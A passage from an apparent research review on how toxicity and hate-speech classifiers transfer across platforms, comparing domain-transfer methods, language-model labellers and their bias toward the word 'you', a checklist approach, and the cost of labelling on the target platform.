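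That result casts doubt on a premise of CATCH (Sheth et al., 2024), that the targeted group is the main thing that varies between platforms. CATCH splits each post's representation into two parts. The first is trained to predict the targeted group, and the second to predict whether the post is hateful. A decoder must rebuild the post from both, so that neither can discard too much. Only the second part is used for the final decision. The training doesn't directly penalize the second part for containing clues about the group, so the separation may be incomplete.

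The table gives average macro-F1 over four corpora, from Gab, Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

| Method | Tested on the home corpus | Tested on the other corpora |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| PEACE | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| CATCH | 0.81 | 0.66 |

CATCH scored 5 points higher than HateBERT on other platforms but 8 points lower on the platform it was trained on. We would expect this if some of the information it ignores helps detect toxicity on that platform, like the names of heroes and weapons in game chat. PEACE outperformed HateBERT by about 6 points in its own paper, but by only about 1 point on these corpora.

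All three methods address differences in the texts, but the bound on transfer error suggests they can't correct for disagreements about labels. Their modest gains are consistent with source-specific language causing only part of the loss, though better methods might gain more.

### General language models as classifiers

With Perspective closing, many sites and researchers will probably use a general language model to judge whether a comment is toxic. Such a model is trained on text from most platforms, so slang should cause fewer errors. It also hasn't learned what counts as toxic from one small corpus in which, for example, mentions of football predict a sexism label.

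In the case study of CATCH, GPT-4, an old general model, performed about as well as CATCH, a method designed for transfer. GPT-4 averaged a macro-F1 of 0.65 with a few examples from each platform, and CATCH averaged 0.66 after training on other platforms.

Yue and Vance studied the errors of newer models on 1.25 million news comments from Civil Comments. They asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 the question the original raters had answered, and found that the models tend to wrongly treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. The table shows the share of non-toxic comments the models flagged, by the number of second-person words such as "you" or "your".

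| Labeller | None | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet (5% sample) | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| A single human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

Haiku flagged 22% of all comments, while Yue and Vance set Detoxify's threshold so that it flagged 7.6%, the share the raters called toxic. This difference inflates the contrast between the two models. But the error remained when the language models had to flag about as many comments as the raters. All seven language models in the study flagged non-toxic comments 3.3 to 5.1 times as often when the comments contained at least four words like "you" as when they contained none. For the trained classifiers, the ratio was 1.0 to 3.2.

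Comments addressed to someone might simply be ruder, so Yue and Vance tested the effect of changing only the pronouns. Replacing "you" with "they" in clearly harmless replies deep in a thread lowered Haiku's flagging rate from 28.4% to 19.5%. Replacing "they" with "you" in other harmless replies raised it from 9.8% to 14.6%. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

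Haiku tends to treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity, which can produce false findings about a platform. Replies deeper in a thread use "you" more often, so toxicity appeared to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level under Haiku's labels. Under the raters' labels, it fell slightly, by 0.12 points. Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself made the false rise larger, as did letting it reason at length before answering.

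Yue and Vance then tested Haiku on comments from other platforms. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, it flagged harmless comments with a second-person word than those without one. In the right-hand column, Haiku answered the question that the corpus's raters had been asked, for example about hate speech.

| Source of the comments | Asked about toxicity | Asked the corpus's own question |
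|---|---|---|
| News sites (toxicity) | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Wikipedia (personal attacks) | 16.5 | 7.8 |
| Reddit (abuse) | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Reddit (hate speech) | 23.7 | 2.9 |
| Gab (hate speech) | 28.4 | 5.9 |
| Chatbot dialogues (unsafe turns) | −0.2 | – |

The left-hand column exaggerates the error on the forums, because a comment can be insulting, and so toxic, without being hate speech. The right-hand column avoids this problem and still shows the error on every forum.

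An error that recurs on news sites, Wikipedia, Reddit and Gab must come largely from the model, since those platforms have little else in common. In the chatbot dialogues, however, having at least one second-person word in a turn made no difference overall. More than half of the harmless turns there address the other party, so the model may treat "you" as normal in that setting, but the study doesn't establish the reason. A general model removes the influence of one small corpus but adds its own bias, and the effect of that bias still depends on how people write on the target platform.

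### Telling the model what counts as harm

In the same experiment, Haiku also judged the same comments from Qian's Reddit and Gab corpora under two questions with different definitions. The share of hateful comments it caught isn't in the paper but can be calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Comments | Question | Harmless comments flagged | Hateful comments caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Toxic? | 33.1% | 95% |
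| Reddit | Hate speech? | 5.8% | 44% |
| Gab | Toxic? | 37.5% | 98% |
| Gab | Hate speech? | 12.6% | 78% |

The comments, the raters' labels and the model stayed the same, so changing the question must account for the differences. The new question lowered the false positive rate by 27 points on Reddit and 25 on Gab, which is strong evidence that definitions alone can produce large gaps between corpora. It also made Haiku miss more than half of the hateful Reddit comments. Evidently, either the new question made Haiku more cautious as well as changing what it looked for, or the raters had applied a broader idea of hate speech than Haiku did.

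A site would want to supply its own rules rather than a researcher's question. Some open models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take a written policy as input along with the text they classify. Jigsaw's 2025 Kaggle competition set a similar task using the rules of Reddit communities. A tester could measure how much the rules help by running one model on a community's comments with and without the rules, then comparing both sets of answers with the moderators' decisions. Written rules can't help much with norms that nobody has written down, such as when "ez" is a taunt.

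*xList-Hate* breaks the definition of hate speech into ten yes-or-no questions. The first eight cover whether a text targets a protected group, is hostile, uses slurs, dehumanises, blames a group for society's problems, calls for discrimination, threatens harm or encourages violence. The last two cover whether the author endorses the message or only quotes it, and whether members of the group would feel attacked. A language model answers each question without access to its other answers. A decision tree, a short chain of if-then rules, then learns from a labelled corpus which combinations of answers count as hate speech.

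The tree is trained on which answers went with the label "hate speech", without access to the words themselves. It can therefore learn a corpus's definition but not its accidental topics, which ordinary training mixes with the definition.

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random hateful text scores higher than a random harmless one. Asking a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model directly whether a text was hate speech gave an AUC of 0.63 on HateXplain and 0.82 on Stormfront. The checklist raised these to 0.80 and 0.92. This comparison somewhat favours the checklist because, unlike direct prompting, it used worked examples in its prompts and a tree trained on labels from other corpora.

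Fine-tuning, in which the language model itself learns from the labelled corpus, is a harder baseline to beat. *xList-Hate* compares its method with fine-tuning for eight models and three training corpora. On corpora other than the one used for training, the fine-tuned models had the higher average AUC in 16 of the 24 comparisons.

The paper calls the checklist more robust because it kept a larger share of its home score, but a method can raise that share by doing worse at home. After training on the Berkeley corpus, for example, the Mistral checklist kept 108% of its home AUC and the fine-tuned model kept 102%. But the fine-tuned model was better at home (0.91 against 0.84) and slightly better elsewhere (0.91 against 0.90).

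The checklist's main advantage is that its performance depends less on the choice of training corpus. Excluding the smallest model and Llama 3.1 8B, which did badly with the checklist, the checklist's average AUC on other corpora was between 0.84 and 0.90. For the fine-tuned models, the range was 0.66 to 0.91. In the worst case, a fine-tuned model trained on HateXplain did little better than chance on HateCheck, with an AUC of 0.52, while the checklist with the same model and training corpus scored 0.95. If accidental features of a training corpus cause many of the failures in transfer, keeping the words of the text from the final classifier should make results more consistent across training corpora. Unstable training of the large model might also explain the worst case.

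### Labels from the target platform

A site can also label some of its own posts. This is the only remedy here that can directly show all three of the site's standards, its language and how common toxicity is there. The number of labels needed depends on how the site plans to use them.

Checking a filter's precision takes the fewest labels. If half of the flagged posts are harmful, labelling 100 of them gives an estimate accurate to within about 10 percentage points, and labelling 400 narrows that to 5. Recall is much harder to measure, because the site also has to find the harmful posts that the filter missed. A random sample containing 100 harmful posts is enough to estimate recall to within about 10 points. At the 0.7% prevalence of hate on Twitter, collecting that many would take roughly 14,000 labels. At the 7.6% prevalence in Yue and Vance's news comments, it would take about 1,300.

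A model can reduce the work by choosing which posts people should label. Suppose it gives each of N posts a probability pᵢ of being toxic, and the site labels post i with a known probability πᵢ, which can be higher for posts the model is unsure about. An estimate of the toxic share is then

(1/N) [Σ pᵢ + Σ (zᵢ − pᵢ) / πᵢ],

where zᵢ is the human label and the second sum runs over labelled posts only. A post with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts 50 times in the correction. On average, the correction removes the model's errors however bad the model is, provided every post had some chance of selection.

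Yue and Vance use a version of this in an auditing method called Threadsafe. In simulations, its error margins were reliable with 250 or more human labels. A thousand labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false finding that toxicity rises deeper in a thread. However, these labels correct a statistic about the whole site and don't improve the model's decisions about single comments.

Training a classifier usually takes thousands of labeled examples. In the HIPPO trial, the five yes-or-no datasets had between about 4,000 and 14,000 training examples each, and adding them raised scores by 3 to 8 points over the version trained on everything else. Data from a closely related source can replace many of the labels needed from the target platform, as ToxBuster's transfer between two Ubisoft games showed.

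Elaborate training on data from other platforms adds little once a classifier has plenty of labels from the target platform. After further training on OLID's tweets, SCL-Fish had a macro-F1 of 81.6, compared with 80.3 for ordinary BERT. Even this small lead is doubtful, because SCL-Fish's first round of training had already included OLID. Pooling datasets also added little in HIPPO, where the pooled model averaged 70.3, compared with 68.0 for separate models trained only on the dataset each was tested on.

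A large number of local labels can also outweigh a stronger model. On the news comments, two classifiers trained partly on Civil Comments labels agreed with the raters' majority at a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. The general language models reached 0.10 to 0.33, depending on the model and prompt, and a single human rater reached 0.43. The classifiers may have trained on some of the test comments, which would inflate their result. Because so many labels were available, the comparison also doesn't show what a few hundred would achieve.

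A classifier trained on a site's own labels also learns the site's way of labelling, including its flaws. Other researchers collected new labels for about 9,900 replies in Civil Comments from raters who could see the comment being answered. Those raters called 1.2% of the replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters, who saw each reply alone. The raters were different people, so the missing context may not explain the whole difference. But a site that labels its comments out of context could easily train a classifier that flags far too many of them.

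### Costs and kinds of shift

These remedies differ greatly in how much computing they need. HIPPO's training took about a day on one high-end graphics processor, and anyone can reuse the result. The checklist is easy to adapt but takes a lot of computing to run, because every post needs ten answers. With the Mistral model, one comment took 1.24 seconds on a single workstation processor. At that speed, checking the roughly 375 million tweets posted on the day that HateDay covers would take about 5,400 such processors 24 hours. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model would need about 800, with somewhat lower accuracy. A site could avoid most of that computing by running the checklist only on posts that a faster classifier flags, but it would then miss whatever the faster classifier misses.

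| Remedy | Main cost | Shift it can address | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled corpora | About a day of training | Differences in language | Conflicting definitions, local prevalence |
| Shared features | More complex training; CATCH also needs labels for targeted groups | Reliance on the source's topics | Differences in labels, loss of useful local clues |
| General language model | One model call per post | Unfamiliar language | The model's own biases and standards |
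| Rules or a checklist | Writing the rules; up to ten model calls per post | Differences in definition | Unwritten norms, local prevalence |
| Local labels | Hundreds of human labels for an audit, thousands for training | All three kinds | Flaws in the labelling, later changes in language |

The remedies also differ in who does the work. A small forum can download a pooled classifier or write down its rules in an afternoon, but it may not have 14,000 posts to label, let alone enough people to label them. It can still label 100 of the posts its filter flags, which is enough to notice if most of them are harmless.
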